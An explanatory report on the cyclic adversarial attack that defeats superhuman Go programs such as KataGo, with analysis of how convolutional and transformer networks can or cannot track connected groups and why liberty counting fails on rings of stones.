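# Architectural blind spots in game-playing neural networks

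## Go, the networks that play it, and the cyclic attack

An architectural blind spot is a kind of input that a neural network misjudges because of its design. The design limits which parts of the input each layer can combine and makes some rules easier to learn than others. Similar mistakes can also come from a training set with too few examples of the right kind, and the board game Go is a good case for telling the two causes apart. Neural-network programs have played Go far above human level for years, but they misjudge some positions that amateurs read correctly, especially those where a large group of stones forms a closed ring. If the design is at fault, a bigger network of the same design will keep making the mistake even after longer training, but if the training set is at fault, adding the right games should fix it.

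### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, counting the points their stones occupy and the empty points they enclose. White receives a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. A weaker player may start with handicap stones on the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. A further rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position.

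Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. Even a group of sixty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if the move takes the group's last liberty and so captures it, because otherwise the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both at once. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. Often two opposing groups each lack two eyes and block each other's escape. The players then race to capture, filling each other's liberties in turn, and the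 group that runs out first is lost. To work out who will win, a player counts the liberties on both sides and checks whose move it is.

The relevant positions are races in which one side's group is a ring. In one example, sixteen black stones form a hollow square, five along each side, with nine points inside. White holds seven of these points, leaving empty the centre, which is an eye, and one corner. Outside, a safe white wall touches the ring everywhere except at two single-point gaps, both dead ends. The ring has three liberties (the two gaps and the inner corner), and the white stones inside have two (the inner corner and the centre).

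If White moves first, White fills one gap, Black plays the inner corner and threatens to capture, and White fills the other gap, capturing the whole ring and the stone Black just added to it, seventeen stones in all. If Black moves first, Black plays the inner corner, White fills a gap, and Black plays in the centre and captures the seven white stones, which leaves the ring with plenty of liberties. Working this out requires only counting to three and knowing whose turn it is. A cyclic group is a group like this one, usually larger and less regular, whose stones form a closed ring around enemy stones.

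### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

The strongest Go programs follow the method of AlphaZero, a 2018 DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. They combine a neural network with a search. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, is the most relevant to this report.

The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. For each addition it walks down from the current position, at every step choosing the move c with the highest score:

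score(c) = V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over all the positions examined beneath move c, P(c) is the policy output's probability for c, N(c) is the number of positions examined beneath c, N is the same count for the position where the move is chosen, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has examined relatively little. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the mirror image of this formula to pick the move that is worst for the program. When the walk leaves the existing tree, the network evaluates the new position and the search updates the averages above it. Each such walk is a visit. After a fixed number of visits, the program usually plays the most-visited move.

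Every estimate in this process comes from the network, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. More visits can therefore correct a bad estimate only if the search reaches positions that the network evaluates properly. If the value output rates a doomed ring as safe until it is captured, the search has to reach the capture.

The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself. Training adjusts the policy output towards the moves that ranked highest in the search and the value output towards the actual winners. The improved network then plays better games, and the cycle repeats. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that training the KataGo network they studied took about 57 million games and at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They judge that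 without search it plays at the level of a weak professional. With 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

In self-play, though, both players use the same network, so they share its mistakes. If the value output wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, neither side has much reason to attack it, and few games will end in a way that corrects the estimate.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

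Wang and colleagues set out to exploit this. They froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers to the victim's 40. It learned only from its own turns in games against the victim, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's play, not copy it.

At the victim's turns, the adversary's search drew a move from the victim's own policy output, whereas an ordinary program's search assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does. This requires running the victim's network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights. The researchers raised the difficulty in stages, starting the adversary against an early, weak KataGo network without search, moving it to a harder opponent whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and ending with the strongest network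 searching 131,072 positions a move.

The first adversary they trained found a cheap trick. It induced KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that applied. The researchers patched the victim so that it could no longer pass early, which left its playing strength about the same, and repeated the attack. The second adversary found something else. It induced the victim to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This is the cyclic attack. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout, with these results:

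| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from few games. With 36 wins in 50, the true rate at ten million visits could reasonably lie between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because KataGo needs over an hour per move at that setting on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

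One game that the team's Go expert annotated shows how the attack unfolds. The adversary opened poorly, and before move 10 the victim, playing Black, had an estimated chance of winning above 90% according to its value output. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of four stones that was dead by normal judgement. Black's stones closed around the square in a ring, which the adversary slowly surrounded over more than a hundred moves, starting at move 74. Until move 189 Black could have saved the ring with simple moves that, in the expert's view, even someone a few months into the game might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In games like this one, the victim's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often a single move before the capture. The adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points in the six sample games against the searchless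 victim on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

More search helps the victim, up to a point. The expert picked ten positions from lost games, each the victim's last chance to win. With the original 1,600 visits, the victim chose the wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But longer training let the adversary set deeper traps. Against victims with far more search, the fatal mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that a victim with a million visits had lost, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits on each.

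### Who can beat whom

The adversary is a bad Go player. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and on the public Go server KGS it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A program that was stronger than KataGo overall would not lose to novices, so these losses are good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting one specific weakness.

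People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack with no computer help. He set up a group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring from outside, and secured the capture before the program defended, while holding enough of the board elsewhere to win once he made the capture. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving that bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

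Other Go programs share this weakness. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even these low rates are notable, because the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's, and the best human players almost never beat either program. Human players using the method did better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and others have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

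In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, but The Korea Times (2026) describes his play as patient and territorial, and no commentator it quotes credits the exploit. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion, was referring to something like the exploit when he said on a livestream that August that a human can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. The only report of his remark is 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news portal.

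### Three explanations

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, count five separately developed programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to the cyclic attack, and reason that a shared property is a more likely cause than a different accident in each. But the programs share at least two properties. As far as outsiders know, they all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring board points. They also all follow the AlphaZero recipe of self-play. The original attack cannot separate the effects of these two properties, so three explanations remain open.

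According to the expressive-limit explanation, no set of weights would let the network compute the right answer for rings. Information about a group has to travel along its stones layer by layer, and a network with that architecture may be unable to keep the count accurate.

A learning bias is a weaker fault, in which suitable weights exist but training settles on a simpler rule that judges ordinary groups correctly and rings incorrectly. Wu suspects that the networks learned a local method of judging groups that fails when a group loops back on itself. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he notes that in many positions the misjudgement disappears once he edits the board to break the ring.

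The data-scarcity explanation attributes the weakness only to the games used in training. Rings are normally very rare, and self-play gives neither side a reason to make or attack them, so the network has little chance to learn about them.

The explanations differ in what they predict when someone changes the network or the training:

| | Bigger network, same design | Different architecture | Ring positions added to training |
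|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive limit | No cure; more depth may only shift the failure to larger rings | Cure, if the new design lacks the limit | Better on the trained shapes, failure on new ones |
| Learning bias | Little change, since the simple rule still fits the games | Could go either way, depending on which rules the new design favours | Better, but perhaps only narrowly until the examples are varied enough to defeat the simple rule |
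| Data scarcity | Little change | Little change | Cure, including for shapes outside the training set |

These predictions separate the explanations less clearly than a table suggests. Training on the attack might correct the network's errors on the rings in the training set, but a new adversary might soon find other rings that work. A commenter on the post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* expected this from an architectural fault and compared it to squeezing a balloon. But a learning bias predicts the same result, and so does data scarcity if the added positions were too few or too similar. If a network of a quite different design, trained by the same self-play, also failed, convolution could not be the sole cause, but the failure could still come from scarce data or from a bias that both designs share.

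A strict expressive limit is the easiest of the three to refute, because a single network of the same design that judged rings correctly at every size would be enough. The adversary is a possible counterexample, but the evidence is mixed. It is also a small convolutional network, its games have included a great many rings, and its value output is much steadier than the victim's during these games. However, it was trained on a narrow set of positions, and in four of ten lost games that the team's expert reviewed, it failed to capture a ring it could have captured. The expert attributed this mainly to the adversary's poor model of a victim that searches, but did not rule out that the adversary also misjudges rings.

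The three explanations can all be true together. A learning bias affects which rule a network learns only where the training games are consistent with more than one, so it needs some scarcity of data before it does harm. How much extra data would be enough depends on how strong the bias is. A rule that is possible in principle but takes nearly all of a network's layers to compute may be one that training hardly ever finds, in which case there is no sharp line between an expressive limit and a learning bias. What convolution can compute at a given depth can at least be studied mathematically, without playing any Go.

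## What convolution and attention can compute about connected stones

A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for every point of the board. In the input, the channels encode plain facts, such as whether a black stone occupies the point. Each layer then computes new channels for a point from the old channels of the nine points in the 3×3 window around it. With one old and one new channel, the calculation is

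new(p) = ReLU(b + Σ w(d) · old(p + d))

Here d runs over the nine offsets in the window, w and b are weights that training adjusts, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Real layers have many channels and sum over all of them in the same way. Every point uses the same weights, so a layer applies one local rule across the whole board.

### How far information travels

After one layer, the channels at a point depend on that point and its eight neighbours. The second layer combines the channels at nine such points, so the dependence extends to two steps. After L layers, a point depends on points at most L steps away, where a diagonal step counts as one. These points form a square with 2L + 1 points along each side, called the theoretical receptive field. Opposite corners of a 19×19 board are 18 steps apart, so 18 layers let every point depend on every other.

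Most of KataGo's networks are much deeper than that. They consist of residual blocks, short stacks of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a training run in which the network grew from 6 blocks to 20. An ordinary block has two 3×3 layers, and the newer nested blocks have four, according to the source code of miniosl, a game-programming library that borrows the design. The update log of KataGo gives the later sizes, which imply these depths:

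| KataGo network | 3×3 layers in its blocks |
|---|---|
| 6 blocks (2019) | 12 |
| 20 blocks (2019) | 40 |
| 40 blocks (the victim of the cyclic attack) | 80 |
| 60 blocks (used for self-play from January 2022) | 120 |
| 18 nested blocks (2023) | 72 |
| 28 nested blocks (2024) | 112 |
| 40 nested blocks (2026) | 160 |

Only the 6-block network is too shallow to span the board. KataGo's developers warn on their *Extra Networks* page that a modern network of this size may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races, where they consider Go networks weak in general. The victim's 80 layers could carry information across the board more than four times, but it still loses to the 6-block adversary, which has a shorter reach.

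KataGo also uses global pooling to carry information beyond the window. In two or three of its blocks, and again near its outputs, a pooling layer computes three numbers for each of several channels: the average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. Another layer turns these numbers into one adjustment for each channel in another set and adds it at every point. Wu found that this greatly improved the later stages of training.

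Pooling preserves totals but not locations. If a channel marks the three liberties of one group, its average is 3/361, and the network can recover the count however far apart the liberties are. If the channel marks the liberties of every black group, the average gives only their combined total. Pooling can therefore count a ring's liberties only after earlier layers have separated the ring from the other groups.

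The theoretical receptive field includes every point that can affect a result, however slightly. The effective receptive field describes how much each point affects it, which researchers measure by computing how strongly the result changes with each input. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

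The cause is the number of routes that information can take. Along one line of the board, each layer can shift information one point left, one point right or not at all. Eighteen layers allow 3¹⁸ routes, about 387 million, and only one of them leads 18 points to the left. If all the weights were equal, influence would spread like a random walk, with a standard deviation of √(2L/3) points after L layers, or about 3.5 points after 18 layers and 7.3 after 80. Training can strengthen the distant routes, but it has to overcome a strong initial bias toward nearby points.

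A short effective reach may well contribute to the misjudgement of rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* attributes the problem to distance, saying that rings are long-range patterns that AlphaZero's architecture cannot handle effectively. But a limit on theoretical reach cannot explain the failure of an 80-layer network. Unlimited reach does not solve the problem either, since the *Adversarial policies in Go* team built a Go program on a vision transformer and it remained vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

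### Following a group stone by stone

Whether two stones belong to the same group depends on the stones between them. The standard way to find a group is flood fill, which marks one stone, then marks every stone of the same colour next to a marked stone, and repeats the second step until nothing changes.

A convolutional layer can carry out one round of this exactly. Let s(p) be 1 where there is a black stone and 0 elsewhere, and let m(p) be 1 at the marked stones. The layer computes

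a(p) = m(p) + m(left) + m(right) + m(above) + m(below) + 5 · s(p) − 5

and outputs two channels, ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 1). Their difference is the new mark. On a black stone the two fives cancel, so a(p) is the number of marked stones among that point and its four neighbours, and the difference is 1 if there is at least one. Anywhere else a(p) is negative, and both channels are zero. The next layer can take the difference as part of its own sum, so each round costs one layer.

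In the ring of sixteen black stones described earlier, five along each side, a flood fill that starts at one corner marks two more stones in each round. The eighth round marks the opposite corner. Across the board, that corner is only four diagonal steps away, so four layers are enough for information about it to arrive, but not for flood fill to establish that the two corners belong together. (The window includes diagonal neighbours, so a cleverer layer could cut the corner on the way and save one round.)

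The difference grows when a group winds. Suppose black stones fill every second line of the board, ten lines of 19, and a single stone joins each line to the next, alternately at the right and left edges. This makes one group of 199 stones. Its two end stones are 18 steps apart across the board but 198 along the stones, and removing any stone between them cuts the group in two. A network could have both ends well within its receptive field and still need 198 rounds of flood fill, or about 180 if the fill can move diagonally at the corners. That is more layers than any network in the table has.

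No sensible game contains such a group, and the rings in the cyclic attack are much shorter. In a ring of 60 stones, the farthest stone is 30 steps away, so flood fill would use 30 of the victim's 80 layers. If the network then had to carry a result back to the starting stone, that would take another 30 layers, though global pooling could reduce this number. Flood fill fits into the network, but the round trip without pooling would use most of the layers.

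A network could also find connected stones without flood fill. After 18 layers, every point could hold a copy of the whole board, and the remaining layers could work out the connections at each point without moving information any further. This needs much wider layers. A plain record of which of the 361 points hold black stones and which hold white takes 722 channels, and Wu's 20-block network has 256.

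### What attention changes

A transformer replaces the 3×3 window with attention. The layer computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers, for each part of the board. It compares each part's query with the keys of all the others, converts the matches into weights, and adds up the information from the other parts using those weights. Any part can draw on any other in the first layer, so the theoretical receptive field is already the whole board.

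Attention removes the limit on reach, but the network still needs several layers in sequence. In one layer, the stone at one end of a winding group of 199 stones could draw on all the others. But it would receive a weighted sum of their channels, and whether the stones form an unbroken chain depends on which stones touch each other. One layer can match pairs of stones, and later layers have to combine those matches into longer connections.

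Attention can make these steps much longer than convolution can. Suppose each stone's channels list every stone within r steps of it along the group. An attention layer can match two stones whose lists overlap, and which are therefore at most 2r steps apart, and add the second stone's list to the first stone's. The first list then extends to 3r steps. Starting from immediate neighbours, the lists extend to 3 steps after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. Five layers would cover the 198 steps of the winding group, because 3⁵ is 243.

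A group of stones can be treated as a graph, a set of points with links between some of them, in which each stone is linked to the stones it touches. The diameter of a graph is the number of steps between its two most distant connected points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can correctly decide which points are connected by a path in every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. If its weights are never negative, there is always some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 that it gets wrong. A network that passes information only between neighbours extends its reach by one step per layer.

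### Proofs and conjectures

The oldest theorem on this subject is from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. They studied a device that adds up the weighted outputs of many detectors and compares the sum with a threshold. They proved that if each detector covers only a region of limited size, no choice of weights lets the device decide whether a figure is connected.

The proof uses three long parallel rows of black stones on a large enough board. At each end, more black stones join the middle row to either the top row or the bottom row. All three rows form one group if one end joins the top row and the other joins the bottom row. Otherwise, one row stays separate.

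No local detector covers both ends, so the device's sum consists of a constant, a contribution from the left end (A for a top join, B for a bottom join) and a contribution from the right end (C for a top join, D for a bottom join). The sums for the connected figures, which include A + D and B + C, must exceed the threshold, while the sums for the separate figures, which include A + C and B + D, must fall below it. Both pairs add up to A + B + C + D, so no weights can meet both conditions.

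A few convolutional layers followed by an average over the board and a single threshold are such a device. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, because each layer applies a ReLU to the previous layer's results, which is how flood fill avoids this limitation.

Message-passing networks have a different limit. They work on graphs, and in each layer every point combines the channels of the points linked to it, without regard to their order or identity. If all the points in a ring of 24 and in two separate rings of 12 start with the same channels, every point has two neighbours with identical channels. All the points therefore stay identical after every layer, and no number of layers lets the network tell the two graphs apart. This proof depends on the points having no labels. If each point had its own label, the network could follow the labels around each ring.

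The strict form of this limit doesn't apply to convolution, because convolution has separate weights for left, right, above and below, and a ring on a Go board has to turn corners. But a stone on a long straight side of a ring has the same local surroundings as a stone in an open chain. Without labels, information that has travelled around a ring is hard to distinguish from information about new stones, so a network that counts liberties by adding them up along the group could count some more than once.

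The main result on how many layers transformers need to decide connectivity relies on the same pair of graphs. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a transformer of limited width needs a number of layers at least proportional to log D to decide connectivity on all graphs of diameter up to D. The proof assumes the one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture, which is unproven. Under this conjecture, a cluster of computers, each with too little memory for the whole graph, needs about log n rounds of communication to distinguish one cycle of n points from two cycles of n/2.

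*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of tasks equivalent to connectivity. It proves that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for these tasks. Its claim that fewer layers would fail depends on the same conjecture, and even if the conjecture holds, very wide networks or networks with an enormous number of blank extra inputs could be exceptions.

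*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers as a sufficient depth for a graph of n points, or 36 layers for the 361 points of a Go board. However, the construction pads the input to roughly n³ items, about 47 million here, so it proves that a solution exists without providing a practical one.

*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) gives a lower bound that needs no conjecture, but only for networks that receive the graph as rows of a table listing which points link to which. It also shows that a width proportional to the size of the graph can make up for depth in at least one task. Two layers of that width can detect two points that link to each other in a directed graph, where each link runs in one direction.

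Graph search is easier for a network that writes out its search one step at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are then enough for a complete depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead at each point. A Go network doesn't trace chains of stones this way, because it evaluates a position in a single pass and its search explores moves.

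### Whether training finds the method

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested this on small transformers with an almost unlimited supply of computer-generated problems. Each problem lists the links of a directed graph without cycles, a start, and a goal, and the network has to name the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty of a problem is its lookahead, the number of steps the network must search to find the right path. The first networks had 6 layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 points each.

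The training examples made a large difference. Problems with a long lookahead are exponentially rare in ordinary random graphs, and a network trained on such graphs had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five, which did occur in its training. Another network, trained on a balanced set in which every lookahead was equally common and shortcuts did not work, solved nearly all problems of every kind. When the balanced set included only lookaheads of up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

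They also examined how the successful networks reached their answers, by altering individual attention weights and inputs and recording the effect on 2,000 problems. In most cases they could trace a method that merges paths. The channels for each point hold the set of points that a path connects to it, and each layer joins two such sets, so the range can double with every layer. They did not find this method when they analyzed an untrained network in the same way.

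Larger graphs were much harder. The researchers trained 14 networks for each graph size, each with 8 layers, 236 million examples and a different random starting point. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned even the training problems fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 points, with four runs for each network size, there was no clear relation between the size of the network and the amount of training it needed. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. The researchers allow that much larger networks, or training that starts with easy problems, might still succeed.

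These success rates do not carry over directly to Go. A Go board has 361 points, many more than these graphs, but each point always has the same neighbours, whereas the links in the experiments came in a random order and changed from one problem to the next.

Ye and colleagues found a failure closer to the one in Go. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, in which each pair of points had an 8% chance of a link. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate ten-point chains. Two layers should have been enough, because the ends of each chain are 3² = 9 steps apart. Adding layers and trying many other training settings did not solve the problem.

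The researchers found that the networks failed because they treated two points as connected if both had many links, a shortcut that is usually right in random graphs but useless for chains. Some training graphs contained paths longer than nine steps, which a two-layer network cannot follow. On those graphs only the shortcut reduced the error, so training strengthened it. When the researchers removed these graphs, the same kind of network learned to judge the two chains correctly. Training graphs can also be too easy. One-layer networks, which can follow paths of at most three steps, did not learn a general method when no training graph had a diameter above two.

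In this experiment an expressive limit led to a learning bias, which a change in the training data removed. The limit concerned only the longest paths, but it made the network misjudge shorter ones that it could have followed. Something similar could happen in Go, where a network might misjudge a ring of moderate size because a rough rule worked better on larger or more tangled groups. These are small networks on an artificial task, so they can show only that such a chain of causes is possible.

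### A board of fixed size

The bounds on transformer depth describe what happens as graphs grow without limit, but a Go board has a fixed size. Two stones in the same group on a 19×19 board are at most 360 steps apart, so 360 rounds of flood fill would find any group. By the count of Ye and colleagues, six layers of attention would be enough, since 3⁶ is 729, provided the channels had room for a list of all the points. KataGo switched to transformers for its main training run in August 2026. Judging by its name, its latest network, b11c768, has 11 blocks and 768 channels, so it seems to have enough depth and width by that idealised measure.

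The number of possible positions is also finite, so some network is large enough to evaluate every one correctly. A particular network could still have too few layers and channels to follow every ring while doing everything else that good play requires. None of these theorems establishes whether KataGo, with its 80 convolutional layers, has this limit. For a deep enough network, the right weights exist, but training on self-play games may not find them.

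## Why counting liberties fails on a ring of stones

If training did not find the right weights for rings, it must have found some other rule that works on nearly everything else. David Wu, KataGo's developer, made the most specific proposal for that rule in a comment under the forum name polytope. Because of the 3×3 window, information about a group has to move from neighbour to neighbour, and training adjusts each layer's step separately. Wu suggests that this makes it easy to learn a rule that uses some channels for partial liberty counts. Each layer moves the counts one stone along the group, and each stone adds its own liberties before the count moves on. If a count of 3 arrives at a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty to its north, a count of 4 moves on to the west.

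This works for any group that has ends. On a ring, the counts never reach an end and keep collecting the same liberties.

### Twelve stones in a line and in a ring

Number the stones of an unbranched group in order, and let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties that stone i touches. R(i) is the count that arrives at stone i from the left and L(i) the count that arrives from the right. Both start at zero, and each step replaces them with

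R(i) = ℓ(i − 1) + previous R(i − 1)

L(i) = ℓ(i + 1) + previous L(i + 1)

The message into a stone is therefore the previous stone's own liberties plus the message the previous stone received. At the end of a line, where there is no previous stone, the message is zero. The total at stone i is ℓ(i) + R(i) + L(i).

Suppose a group has 12 stones, and stones 1, 5 and 9 each have one liberty that no other stone touches, so the group has three liberties. If the stones form a line, R(i) after t steps is the sum of the liberties on the t stones to the left of i. R(i) stops growing once t reaches the number of stones on that side. Every stone's total reaches 3 within 11 steps and stays there.

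If stone 12 connects to stone 1, as in a hollow square with four stones on each side, the group still has the same three liberties. But after 12 steps each message has gone around the ring once, includes any liberty of the stone it has reached, and equals 3. After 24 steps it equals 6. The messages from the two directions then add up to 12, and a stone with a liberty of its own adds 1 to get 13.

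| Steps | Line, stone 1 | Line, stone 3 | Ring, stone 1 | Ring, stone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 80 | 3 | 3 | 41 | 40 |

Stopping early would not fix this. Stone 1 has the right total from step 4 to step 7, but stone 3's count goes straight from 2 to 4, because stone 9 is opposite it and stone 9's liberty arrives from both sides at once.

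The last row uses one step for each of the 80 layers in the network that lost to the cyclic attack. The error is smaller on the longer rings that occur in real games. On a ring of 60 stones, each message travels around the ring one and a third times in 80 steps, so the rule counts each liberty two or three times. It would count four liberties as at least eight, which is enough to reverse the expected result of a capturing race.

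Most groups branch, so the rule needs a separate message for each neighbour. The message from stone u to stone v is u's own liberties plus every message that u received, except the one from v. Without that exception, v would get its own count back, and even a line of stones would give the wrong total. In a group without loops (a tree), only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once and the total is right. A loop adds another route, and every further lap adds one more, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly.

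### Marking, adding and what a correct count needs

Flood fill works on rings because marking a stone again changes nothing, however many times the mark goes round. The same is true of any yes-or-no property that spreads along the group, such as whether it has at least one liberty. But when the network counts liberties by adding, a liberty's signal increases the total every time it arrives. The difficulty begins at two, where the network has to distinguish two liberties from one liberty counted twice.

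Wu notes that a correct rule would need labels showing either where each liberty is or which part of the ring a count has already covered. With labelled liberties, each stone could merge the lists it receives, remove duplicates and count what remains. But a full list would need a channel for every point on the board, which is more channels than the losing network has. A shorter list might be enough for a group close to capture, though the network would still need a compact code for positions and a way to compare the codes in every layer.

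Another solution is for the network to treat the ring as a line by cutting it at one stone. It could choose that stone by, for instance, passing the highest position label around the ring, since repeated laps don't change the highest label, just as they don't change a mark. Every count would then stop at the chosen stone. On a ring of 60 stones, choosing the stone takes 30 steps and a full count there takes 59 more. The total of 89 exceeds the 80 layers available, although diagonal shortcuts and global pooling could save some steps.

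These constructions are theoretical, and a trained network may count less neatly. But they show why the correct rule is harder to compute than the wrong one, even for a group whose liberties a person can count by looking.

### Why training would keep the wrong rule

The simpler rule for counting liberties is almost always right. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Learning to handle them would use some of the network's capacity and improve its predictions in almost no games.

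Even on a ring, the wrong rule often predicts the outcome correctly. In an earlier forum post, which luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu points out that many large rings are alive. A network that counts six eyes where there are two is still right that the group survives. Only the rings that die produce an error for training to correct, and the previous estimate of rarity applies to those rings.

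Small rings are a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. If counts went round every loop until the last layer, the shortest loops would have the largest errors, because they allow the most laps. Yet networks correctly judge the small ring of stones around a single-point eye, which appears in nearly every game. Wu answers that a few layers can recognise such a shape as a whole, and that the network needs to learn it anyway to recognise eyes. This is plausible, but it means the network has at least two methods, one for compact shapes and one for long chains. The hypothesis doesn't specify the size at which the network switches between them.

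Wu says he is more than 70% confident in the broad claim that convolution makes a simple local rule easy to learn and that rings are too rare in the training data to correct it. He allows that the details may be wrong and that other effects may contribute. His explanation combines a learning bias with scarce data, and it does not require a limit on what the network can represent.

### Liberties or eyes

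Taken literally, the liberty version conflicts with the way KataGo works. The network's inputs, as listed by Wu, include separate channels for stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. An ordinary algorithm computes these counts before the network runs and makes no mistakes on rings, so KataGo would receive the correct count for the 12-stone ring above. According to Wang and colleagues, these inputs reduce an older fault, in which programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture.

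KataGo could therefore miscount literal liberties only when a group has four or more. But the victim often wrongly estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture, even though the ring by then had so few liberties that the input channels marked them exactly.

Counting eyes instead of liberties avoids this conflict. The post that luigi quotes describes the faulty rule as walking along the group in every direction and adding up "eyes and/or liberties" until each direction ends. A living group can have exactly two liberties if both are eyes, so a low liberty count does not prove that a group is in danger. If a ring has one eye and one outside liberty, a rule that counts the eye twice would treat the ring as alive.

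Counting one eye too many should also cause a larger error than counting one liberty too many. The value of a liberty depends on the groups nearby, and a surrounded group without eyes can die even with many liberties if its neighbours are safe. A group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so training should push a network's predictions for such groups close to certainty. This fits the victim's extreme confidence, although no one has shown that the network counts the same eye twice.

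In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. Players tell real eyes from false ones by looking at the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is usually false, meaning that the stones around it are connected only through the eye. The opponent can then threaten one part and force the owner to fill the eye. On a ring, the parts are also connected around the rest of the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep it alive, in a shape players call a two-headed dragon.

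The false-eye rule makes a network underrate rings, but the cyclic attack depends on a network that overrates them, so the rule cannot explain the attack by itself. It may be a separate error, or a sign that the networks use several local rules that all fail on loops. In the same interview, Wu says people are "not entirely sure" why neural networks make this kind of mistake.

### Cutting the ring

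The strongest evidence that the loop itself matters comes from editing positions. The blog post Wu commented on objected that KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group, so faulty liberty counting could not fully explain the failure. Wu replied that this contrast supported his view, since KataGo handles inner liberties well until a large loop appears.

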